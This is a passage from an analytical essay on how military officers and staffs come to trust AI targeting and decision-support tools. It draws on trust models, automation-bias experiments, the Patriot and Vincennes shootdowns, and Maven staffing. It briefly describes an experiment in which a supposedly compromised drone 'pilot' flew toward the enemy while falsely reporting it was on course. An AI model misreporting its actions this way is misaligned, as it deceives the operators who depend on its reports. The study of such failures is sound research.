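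If the decoy had come first, her trust would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.29, about twice as far. After the 18 successes it would still have reached 0.80, because the order of events doesn't change the model's final result, although it probably does affect the trust of a person who has just watched the mistake.

Longer experience does not close the gap between trust and performance either. If the machine is right with a constant probability r, trust settles at

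r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

With the colonel's weights, this comes to 0.86 for a program that is right 18 times in 19, and 0.75 for one that is right nine times in ten. If her trust is read as an estimate of how often the program is right, it stays permanently too low. The risk that a false mark will kill people should be considered when deciding whether to rely on the program, rather than by weighting failures heavily in the estimate, because the possible harm changes from task to task while the program's record stays the same.

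Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who searched images from simulated drones for threats while steering the drones with a joystick. Each person did 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one. The model used a person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the others with a typical error of 0.072. Two older models had larger errors, 0.101 and 0.139, though Guo and Yang had simplified them to use only the drones' record. The pattern did not fit some people whose trust swung up and down, or four participants who almost always reported very low trust.

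The model assumes that people find out immediately whether the machine was right, but in an operation, nobody may ever learn what was under a camouflage net. The model also assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, which software updates make unlikely.

### One figure for two kinds of target

The colonel's 0.80 combines conditions that she should count separately. Suppose 17 of the 19 vehicles stood on open ground in daylight, and the program got all of them right. The other two were in a wood where the enemy had set out decoys, and the program got one right and one wrong. If she keeps two counts, each starting from a = b = 2, her trust is 19/21, or 0.90, on open ground and 3/8, or 0.38, among the decoys. The second figure is little more than a guess because it comes from only two vehicles, but with a separate count she can see how little evidence she has.

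A larger test can hide the same problem. Suppose a program is right 98% of the time in clear conditions and 30% of the time against decoys, and it is tested on 950 vehicles in clear conditions and 50 decoys. It gets 946 right, or about 95%, so an officer who trusts it at 95% is well calibrated on average. But in battle the enemy chooses the mix, and has every reason to choose one that makes the program fail. If half of the vehicles are decoys, accuracy falls to 64% without any change in the program.

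Cancro and colleagues point out that even if a program was 99% accurate in testing, an officer cannot tell whether it is wrong about the vehicle in front of her, or whether that vehicle resembles anything in its training data. The program's own confidence may not help her either. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, cites a press report on an Air Force targeting program that appeared to succeed 90% of the time but whose real success rate was nearer 25%.

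Each separate count contains less evidence than a combined count would. If the officer could already tell the decoys from the tanks, she would not need the program, so she has to sort by things her staff can know beforehand, such as the weather, the camera angle, or an intelligence report of decoys in that sector.

### Training a drone crew to expect failure

If people misjudge a machine, training might correct them before the mission starts. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. Their 30 teams each had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who together operated a simulated drone. The navigators and photographers were volunteers aged 18 to 33, mostly from around Arizona State University. They believed the pilot was a computer program with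 limited language skills, but it was a member of the research staff following a script in another room.

To photograph a target, the navigator had to send the pilot its position and restrictions, the pilot and photographer had to agree on altitude, speed and camera settings, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good. Ten teams received each kind of training:

- In coordination training, the pilot offered and requested information after 20 seconds, where the usual script had a delay of 60 seconds. The researchers hoped the others would pick up the habit.
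- In calibration training, participants heard that the pilot was "still in development" and made mistakes. During practice it was slow to answer, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again.
- Control training covered the basic tasks only.

Each team then flew five missions of 40 minutes. The first went smoothly, and the other four contained two failures each. In some cases equipment failed, and the photographer's flight data disappeared or the link from photographer to pilot stopped working. In others the supposed agent, the pilot, failed. Twice it misunderstood messages. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course, and the team had to notice and alert an intelligence contact. Teams had between five and a half and ten minutes to overcome each failure.

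| Measure | Coordination training, against control | Calibration training, against control |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming failures of the agent | Better | No clear gain |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No difference | No difference |
| Efficiency at each target | Better | No clear gain |
| Information offered per request | More | No clear difference |
| "I trusted the pilot", after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |
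| Eight-question trust scale | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with failures of the agent, but neither did. They suggest that coordination training sped up a narrow routine, while a dead link required a new route through another teammate, which nobody had practised.

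The calibration group's steady trust is doubtful evidence that its members had realistic expectations, though the researchers read it that way. The effect showed up on one question but not on the longer scale, and the researchers did not compare anyone's trust with the pilot's actual reliability. Every group met the same failures, so the groups that ended with lower trust may have judged the pilot more accurately.

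The experiment also gave teams few ways to act on their trust. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so a team that distrusted the pilot could only keep sending messages or give up. Calibrated trust might have made more difference in a headquarters where an officer can send a scout to check. The groups were also small. Ten teams each met three failures of the agent, so each type of training was tested on only 30 failures. Even so, half an hour of slides and one 40-minute practice mission with a teammate who shared information early had effects that lasted for hours, and a commander can arrange such training with few resources.

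### After an error

Most research on restoring trust looks at what a robot communicates after a mistake, such as an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports mixed findings on which works best. It also cites an experiment on physical work with a robot in which trust rose gradually and fell further after each mistake, much as in the Beta model.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) studied people in construction-style tasks in which a robot succeeded, failed on purpose and apologised. The apology made people feel better about working with the robot but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. They became less willing to give it work again after as few as two errors. The apology worked better when the robot delivered things than when it gave information. This is discouraging for decision-support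 systems, which only give information. The paper recommends combining apologies with corrective action, and having the robot ask for human confirmation after repeated errors.

People who have seen a robot apologise and not improve are right to withhold trust. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), participants chose whether to let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. After a failure, they received a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The robot's chance of success was 75% throughout, so any message that raised trust did so without improving the robot's performance. An explanation can help if it tells the user which tasks the robot tends to fail at, but a promise without a repair gives the user no good reason to trust the robot more.

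Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, treat repairing trust as one of several options. A team can raise trust, lower it when the robot no longer suits the task, or reduce how much trust the task requires by taking more control. Suppose a robot is watching a target building when a civilian needs help to leave the area. Under Webb and Hunt's approach, the robot would let a person decide whether it should keep watching or help, following rules that the team agreed before the mission. The framework has had little testing so far, but one of its merits is that it does not treat more trust as always better.

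A sensible repair would begin with finding out why the colonel's tank program marked the decoy. If the engineers fix the fault, the staff should test the new version against decoys and start a fresh count. If they cannot fix it, the colonel's trust in the program should stay low where there are decoys, and the staff can send a scout whenever it marks something in the wood.

### Trust at second hand

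The colonel will probably never sit in front of the tank program. She knows it through a watch officer, who may know it through a sergeant. Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the influences on trust, and Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the Beta model to cover them. When a teammate reports more trust in a machine than the listener has, the listener's a rises by

weight × trust in the teammate × difference between the two trust ratings

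If the teammate reports less trust, b rises in the same way.

Guo, Yang and Shi tested whether people's trust in a drone depends on their partners' reports as well as their own experience. In the study, 15 pairs of people searched for threats with two simulated drones, one accurate 90% of the time and the other 60%. After each of 15 sessions, the partners rated the drone they had just used, told each other their ratings, and then rated the other drone. A model that included both direct experience and partners' reports fitted these ratings with typical errors of 0.057 and 0.082 for the two drones, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a model that included only direct experience. So people did use their partners' reports, although the fuller model would probably fit somewhat better anyway because it has two extra weights per person for each drone.

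Suppose the colonel starts again with a = b = 2 and has never seen the program work. Her watch officer rates it at 0.9, she trusts him at 0.8, and the weight is 5. Then a rises by 5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6, and her trust goes from 0.50 to 0.64. If two more officers, whom she trusts as much, also report 0.9, her trust reaches 0.73. But all three may have watched the same demonstration, or two may be repeating what the first told them. Her trust would then have risen three times on one piece of evidence. She can guard against this by asking each officer what he saw himself, and under what conditions.

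The model assumes that people report their trust truthfully. This was reasonable for partners of equal standing who shared a bonus, but a captain who knows that the general pushed for the program may keep his doubts to himself, and someone at each level of command can play down the problems reported from below. Webb and Hunt count the command hierarchy and political leaders among those who have to trust a robot, and these people are the least likely to see its mistakes firsthand.

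Soldiers in a hastily assembled team may have no colleagues whose experience they can draw on. Webb and Hunt describe how such a team can base its trust in a robot on a certificate or on the reputation of the service that supplied the robot. This "swift trust" lets the team start work, but a certificate covers only the conditions tested, which may not have included decoys.

Balis and O'Neill describe how French parachute regiments lost confidence when the army introduced machines to pack their parachutes. The army helped restore it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a machine-packed parachute chosen at random. One jump is nearly worthless as a statistical test, because a machine that packed one parachute in a hundred badly would pass 99 times out of 100. But the jump showed that the person who knew the machine best would risk his life on its work, and it gave him a strong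 reason to check that work. A software supplier takes no comparable risk when a colonel follows its program's advice.

### Trust in the institution

Balis and O'Neill divide trust in military AI into five parts: trust in the decision to use it, in the data, in the processing, in the outputs, and in the surrounding organisation. The last part covers headquarters structures, the commander's role, and the checks that would let a force benefit from AI at acceptable risk. They argue this part is the most difficult and arguably the most critical.

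The evidence comes from published research and interviews between September 2021 and February 2022. The best example is Britain's Standing Joint Force Headquarters. It had a new structure with four functions (understand, design, operate and enable), but later went back to the traditional numbered staff branches, such as intelligence, operations and logistics. A 2021 exercise with AI tools exposed weaknesses in those branches. Meanwhile, software was advancing faster than the organisation using it. According to an officer interviewed for the research, a British brigade had used automation to make parts of its planning ten times faster.

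But a headquarters can return to its old branches for reasons unrelated to trust in AI. For example, NATO uses the same branches, so returning to them makes it easier to work with allies. Balis and O'Neill also did not measure how hard each of the five parts is to achieve, so their ranking is a judgment.

The ranking also does not follow from Balis and O'Neill's own scheme, which multiplies the five parts, so zero trust in one makes the whole zero. If each part is at 0.9, the product is 0.59. If any one part drops to 0.5, whether it is the organisation or the data, the product is 0.33. The most critical part is therefore the weakest, which will vary from one headquarters to another. The scheme also counts more trust in any part as an improvement, even trust in bad data, although Balis and O'Neill warn against overtrust.

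If the claim is about getting people to use AI, events since 2022 count against it. The number of Maven users doubled in about eight months of 2026, while the Pentagon's testing and oversight offices were short of staff. Either the users trusted the institution anyway, or they did not need to. The claim is more plausible if it is about making trust accurate. An officer cannot keep separate counts for open ground and decoys unless someone records the outcomes, passes on news of updates, and lets a sergeant report failures without hurting his career. The drone-crew experiment also supports this second reading, since changing how teammates shared information helped performance more than changing what they expected of the machine.

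An army could test this directly by giving the same software to similar headquarters, having half of them keep and review such records, and comparing how often each group follows correct recommendations and rejects wrong ones. Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly, and that most of the effort went into features of the machines.

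## How officers and cadets respond to machine advice in experiments

The navigators and photographers in the drone-crew experiment were volunteers, mostly from around a university. Officers have years of training in making decisions and must answer for the results, and their superiors may have told them to use the software. Any of these differences could make officers more or less likely than the volunteers to follow a machine's bad advice. A few experiments have tested military people, and one of the most informative uses a task from a survey of civilians.

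### An aircraft, some advice and a second chance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They had five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft, which was partly hidden. After most answers, they received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The survey described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

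Chance decided whether the advice was right. Since there were only two possible answers, a participant's reaction to advice that contradicted the first answer falls into one of four categories:

| First answer | Advice | Participant keeps the answer | Participant changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Algorithm aversion | Correct use |

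If the advice agrees with the first answer, the round says nothing about either fault.

Horowitz and Kahn's main result counts every change of answer, good or bad, so it does not separate these categories. When the advice came from an algorithm, people who knew least about AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. These estimates come from a statistical model that held other factors constant. The measure of background combined a two-question quiz with questions about what people had heard of AI and whether they had used it or written programs. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, complete beginners avoid AI, people with a little knowledge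 rely on it too much, and the best informed rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve fits that account, but changing 16% of answers is better than changing 25% only if the extra changes were mistakes. There is some evidence that a background in AI helped people choose which answers to change. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as that background increased. The upper end of the curve is uncertain, though, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

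A bigger difficulty is that most participants were not good at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice, so part of what looks like reliance on AI may be people swapping one guess for another. When an algorithm advised them, participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

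### The same task at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

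| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to match wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change to match right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Score for trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The percentages in the first row are lower than those in the second, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this error was impossible. The second row covers only rounds with wrong advice.

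Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups showed it about equally, but this is doubtful. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 of 516 rounds. If the advice was right in about half of the 516, the cadets kept their answer in roughly nine out of ten rounds with right advice. In most of those rounds, they had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. The experiment could still measure aversion if the analysis left out the rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the algorithm.

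### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI helps explain the cadets' better results, though they state that they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), makes a stronger claim, but the study compared two groups that already differed in many ways and did not train anyone.

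West Point selects its students, and these cadets were better at the task before they received any advice. Of the 529 cadets the course director invited, 45% took part, and they may have been keener than the rest. They were also more likely than the civilians to be men (72% against 43%) and to study science or engineering (59% against 36%). The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, when far fewer people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since then, but the comparison is with university students, who are among the heaviest users of AI.

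The gap between the groups remains after statistical adjustment for sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and the adjustment cannot account for effort. Future officers have an obvious reason to take a military identification task seriously, while members of an online survey panel may just want to finish.

The adjustment also casts doubt on the idea that cadets resisted wrong advice because the academy had taught them about AI. If that were the reason, participants with more background in AI should have followed wrong advice less often, but the analysis found no such relationship. The cadets' advantage may still come from military training in general, or equally from ability or motivation. A fairer test would be to give the AI training to a randomly chosen half of a cadet class and then give everyone the aircraft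 task.

Neither low stakes nor time pressure can explain the gap, because neither group risked anything and both had the same seven or ten seconds. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. These conditions limit how far the result applies to war. The survey took a cadet about 12 minutes and involved one aircraft at a time, with no other work waiting. An officer who rejects bad advice under those conditions may accept it when tired and facing thirty more recommendations.

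Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to civilians. (The study's tables give higher overall rates of switching than these.) Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm hardly mattered to the cadets. The "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, so the cadets were responding to a label, though Kahn and colleagues take the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but in a real headquarters the label would come from a supplier or a programme office, and its value would depend on who had done the testing.

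### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer than cadets to decisions about what an army buys and how a headquarters uses it. Future generals and admirals will come from this group. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate a series of invented products, each with a random combination of features. Because the features vary independently, a researcher can estimate how much each one matters by comparing average ratings.

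The officers read about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how many civilians it killed and who regulated it. Each officer rated nine versions from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Versions with the highest precision received an average of 0.70 and those with the lowest precision on offer received 0.59, so

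effect of highest precision = 0.70 − 0.59 = 0.11

One step on the officers' five-point scale is worth 0.25, which means that even the best precision raised trust by less than half a step. The other main effects were:

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy | Person and machine share control | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
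| Gathering intelligence | Carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China, Russia or an ally also had it.

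Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect (−0.31), but the officers already knew how many people each system had killed when they rated it. In an operation, a commander has to decide whether to trust a system before she learns the outcome. The effect may therefore reflect moral disapproval of the result as much as expectations about how the machine will perform. One officer explained his ratings as a ratio of civilians killed to soldiers saved, which is a judgment about whether using a weapon is justified.

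*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of the survey, reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and over 800 ratings. Lushenko surveyed the officers he could reach (a convenience sample), so the percentages may not hold for the US military as a whole. The 2024 account presents the answers as evidence about battlefield technology, while the 2026 article presents them as evidence about strategic decisions. The scenario the officers read fits the battlefield better. An officer who would trust a robot to watch a road might not trust a program that advises on starting a war.

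The officers' ratings were fairly favourable, although Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. Of the average ratings he reports for single features, only the one for systems with the most civilian deaths was below the midpoint, at 0.47.

Cadets, who are younger, seem less demanding than officers. When Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets training at American universities, they trusted the systems more than the officers did. They were also more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission. This seems at odds with the West Point result, in which cadets looked more careful than civilians, but the two studies measured different things. A cadet may rate an inaccurate system generously in a survey and still reject its advice when he can see the aircraft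 himself.

In Britain, Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. Lushenko reports that these officers also weighed a specific set of considerations when judging AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions, and that these largely matched the ones he found in his own research. He takes this as a hint that his results apply to allies. Agreement on what matters would help two armies discuss a shared system, but they could still disagree about how much precision is enough or how many civilian deaths are too many.

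Civilians may differ from officers on autonomy. In three experiments with a representative sample of the US public, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) found that the degree of machine autonomy had little effect on trust in a system's reliability. The officers in Lushenko's study trusted fully autonomous systems less, but he asked about trust in general, so they may have been considering responsibility for a mistake as well as its likelihood.

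### Supporting and following machines without trusting them

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment at the war colleges, which measured officers' trust in military AI and their support for it. Four groups read about AI used for tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight, and a fifth read a description that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Trust was lowest for strategic AI under machine oversight, 18.8% below the fifth group's level. Support was highest for tactical AI under machine oversight, which officers supported significantly more than they trusted. Lushenko calls this a trust paradox and a serious problem.

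An officer can reasonably want the army to acquire a system she distrusts, because she expects it to improve, because the enemy will have it, or because she wants to find out what it can do. This becomes a problem if the army then sends the system to units whose officers feel obliged to use it and keep their doubts to themselves. The survey did not cover what the officers would do in that position.

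Two experiments measured cadets' choices rather than their opinions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot as their adviser and 21 with a person. Each cadet then faced an invented wartime dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians, the option with the fewest deaths overall, and 49% of the cadets with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human adviser changed their answer. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

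This is striking evidence that cadets will change their answer to a grave question when a familiar adviser suggests it. It is weaker evidence that robots and people are equally persuasive, because with only 21 cadets in the human group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered. Since the dilemma has no agreed right answer, the changes do not count as automation bias.

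By contrast, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that labels like those of object-recognition software, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to whether officer cadets fired correctly. The 81 Australian cadets each watched 12 videos of about 20 seconds through the sight of a simulated remote gun. In each video a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and the cadets could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some of the videos carried labels, which might identify a rifle correctly or mark it as something else.

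Yet *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations from 2024 in which random advice from a robot made participants' decisions about 20% less accurate. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their cadets ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. That would fit the aircraft survey, where people changed their answers more often when more of the aircraft was hidden. If they are right, machine advice has the most influence where an officer is least able to check it, which is also where she most needs help. The Australian labels also only named objects and left the cadets to decide whether to shoot, while the robot gave its opinion on that decision.

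### From a survey to a headquarters

Stated trust is a poor guide to what people do. The West Point cadets and the civilians had almost the same trust scores, but the civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often. The war-college officers supported a kind of system they trusted less. Choices in a simulation are better evidence than questionnaire answers, but in all of these studies one person decided alone.

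In the headquarters, a sergeant sees the program's mark on the video, a watch officer passes it on, and the colonel gives the order. Three people might catch an error that one would miss, but each might also assume that another has checked. Experiments on individuals can't show which happens more often. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can over-rely on an algorithm even if none of its members are biased, because its procedures may require them to trust the algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. They propose testing this with teams in a laboratory.

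Such an experiment could put real battalion staffs through a simulated night shift with a program that makes a known number of wrong recommendations, all detectable from other information in the room. Half of the staffs, chosen at random, would have to justify in writing each recommendation they rejected, and the other half each one they accepted. If the first half acted on more of the wrong recommendations, the random assignment would allow researchers to attribute the difference to the rule. The same experiment could test the effect of the commander praising the program beforehand, or of having two people check each recommendation instead of one. Giving AI training to a random half of the staffs would settle the question that the West Point comparison left unanswered. Researchers should also ask everyone about their trust before the shift, to see whether the answers predict anything.

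The obstacle is the number of staffs needed. Suppose trained staffs act on 8% of wrong recommendations and untrained staffs on 18%, roughly the gap between the cadets and the civilians. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers need about 176 wrong recommendations in each group. If each staff receives eight in a shift, each group needs at least 22 staffs, and probably more, because decisions by the same staff tend to be similar. Few laboratories could assemble 44 battalion staffs, but armies already run exercises for their staffs and could include the wrong recommendations in them.

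## How pace, staffing and rules determine reliance in operations

An officer who doubts a program may still follow its recommendations if he has no time to check them and his superiors treat delay as failure. Participants in the experiments had only one task, but in a headquarters the pace of work, the number of staff and the standing rules determine how hard it is to check a recommendation and how much a check is likely to reveal.

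### When a check is worth the delay

Suppose the colonel's tank program recommends firing at a vehicle. The watch officer can pass the recommendation on at once or hold it while someone compares the video with other intelligence. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is right and L the loss if the battalion acts on a wrong one. Acting without a check has an expected loss of (1 − p)·L. A check catches a share d of the errors, so it removes (1 − p)·d·L of that loss, but the delay costs c. The check is worthwhile when

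(1 − p) · d · L > c

Put the loss from a wrong strike at 100 points. If the program is right 95% of the time and a check catches 60% of its errors, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3. It pays when the delay costs 2 and does not when it costs 5. (A check that sometimes rejects a correct recommendation would be worth less.)

Staff cuts lower d. With a full night staff, one analyst can compare new images with old ones while another calls the scouts. An analyst working alone may only have time to confirm that the program marked a vehicle rather than a barn. A faster pace raises c. If a check takes ten minutes, one officer can do six an hour. If ten recommendations arrive every hour, the backlog grows by four an hour. After three hours, the next recommendation has to wait two hours.

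| Situation | p | d | Value of a check | Cost of delay | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff, quiet night | 0.95 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Full staff, heavy fighting | 0.95 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Half the staff, quiet night | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Half the staff, heavy fighting, decoys reported | 0.70 | 0.3 | 9 | 5 | Yes |

In the rule, p reflects the officer's own opinion of the program. A sceptic who puts p at 0.80 values the full-staff check at 12, and an enthusiast who puts it at 0.98 values it at 1.2. If the loss from delay is 1, both should check, and if it is 15, neither should. The rule gives them different answers only when the loss is between 1.2 and 12, so an organisation can make them behave alike by moving the loss outside that range.

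The consequences for the officer may also differ from those for the army. His superior will notice a late strike that night, but a wrong one may not come to light for months, if ever. So c looks large to him and L small, and he may skip checks that the army as a whole would want.

A commander can more easily force people to rely on a machine than to examine its output. She can get almost anyone to accept recommendations by allowing ten seconds for each. If she orders everyone to check them, officers may just sign off, because those with no independent information have nothing to check against. Checking also tends to get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The staff may therefore be least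 alert when a reliable program meets conditions it can't handle.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the known threat from Iraq. The jet's identification transponder had probably failed too.

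The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but they had about a minute to decide, thought a missile was coming at them, and had permission to fire in self-defence. Their training had focused on generic threats and taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but it had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown that the jet was friendly. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

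Almost every condition pushed this crew towards firing. They had no second source, so d was low, and c appeared to be their own lives. Kahn and colleagues regard over-reliance as human error unless procedures tell operators to follow the machine uncritically, and the Patriot crews' training came close to telling them that. Private trust may still have mattered, since the training presumably created some of it.

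The loss of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April is better evidence. Another Patriot battery misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to the ready position without meaning to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired by itself. In that account, nobody decided to trust the classification, but the automatic mode had the same effect as an operator trusting it.

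A 2005 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but that in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had caught every real missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have produced about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so p would have been only about 0.69. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

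### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code that civilian aircraft use, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed the difference to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit the evidence to what they expect.

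Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. This is a slight overstatement. Aegis had correct data on the aircraft's height and transponder code, but the crew had to identify the aircraft, and they seem to have misread or misremembered the data rather than considered and rejected it.

The crew of the Vincennes acted on a false picture even though the Navy had supplied an accurate machine, which counts against the strong claim that organisations fully determine reliance. But the Navy had also made the right data hard to use. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive readings on a small screen to see whether an aircraft was climbing. The airliner had taken off only seven minutes before the ship fired, and the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian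 gunboats. The captain also knew that Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before, after which the Navy removed the Stark's captain from command. He had good reason to think that he could lose his ship and his career if he waited.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

A newer worry than the lack of time the Vincennes's crew faced is that a headquarters will have too few people. The Maven Smart System merges data, marks possible targets and takes a strike request through the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues restate this as a hundredfold saving of time, but Probasco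 compared numbers of people.

The figure comes from interviews with people involved in building the system and from exercises in which units progressed from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco gives no error rates for either cell, so the comparison cannot show whether 20 people caught as many mistakes as 2,000. The general who championed the system judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting. That is a sensible way to get useful software, but it gives nobody a reason to protect d unless efficiency includes avoiding wrong targets.

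Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each either choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. With 2,000 people, each would get two hours. The 2,000-person cell never worked at that pace and spent much of its time collecting data, so the difference doesn't measure how much attention was lost.

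CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that the software can speed up targeting without losing rigour. It quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, who recalled analysts spending 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, the same analysts could examine each target much more closely. Whether they do depends on whether the commander uses the saved time for better checks, more targets or fewer staff. The praise in published accounts is mostly for the last two.

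It is hard to tell from public information how much checking Maven's output needs. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data from 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. With p at 0.6 and the earlier values for d and L, a check would be worth 24. The software has surely improved since then, but Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war with Iran.

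### Lavender and the error threshold

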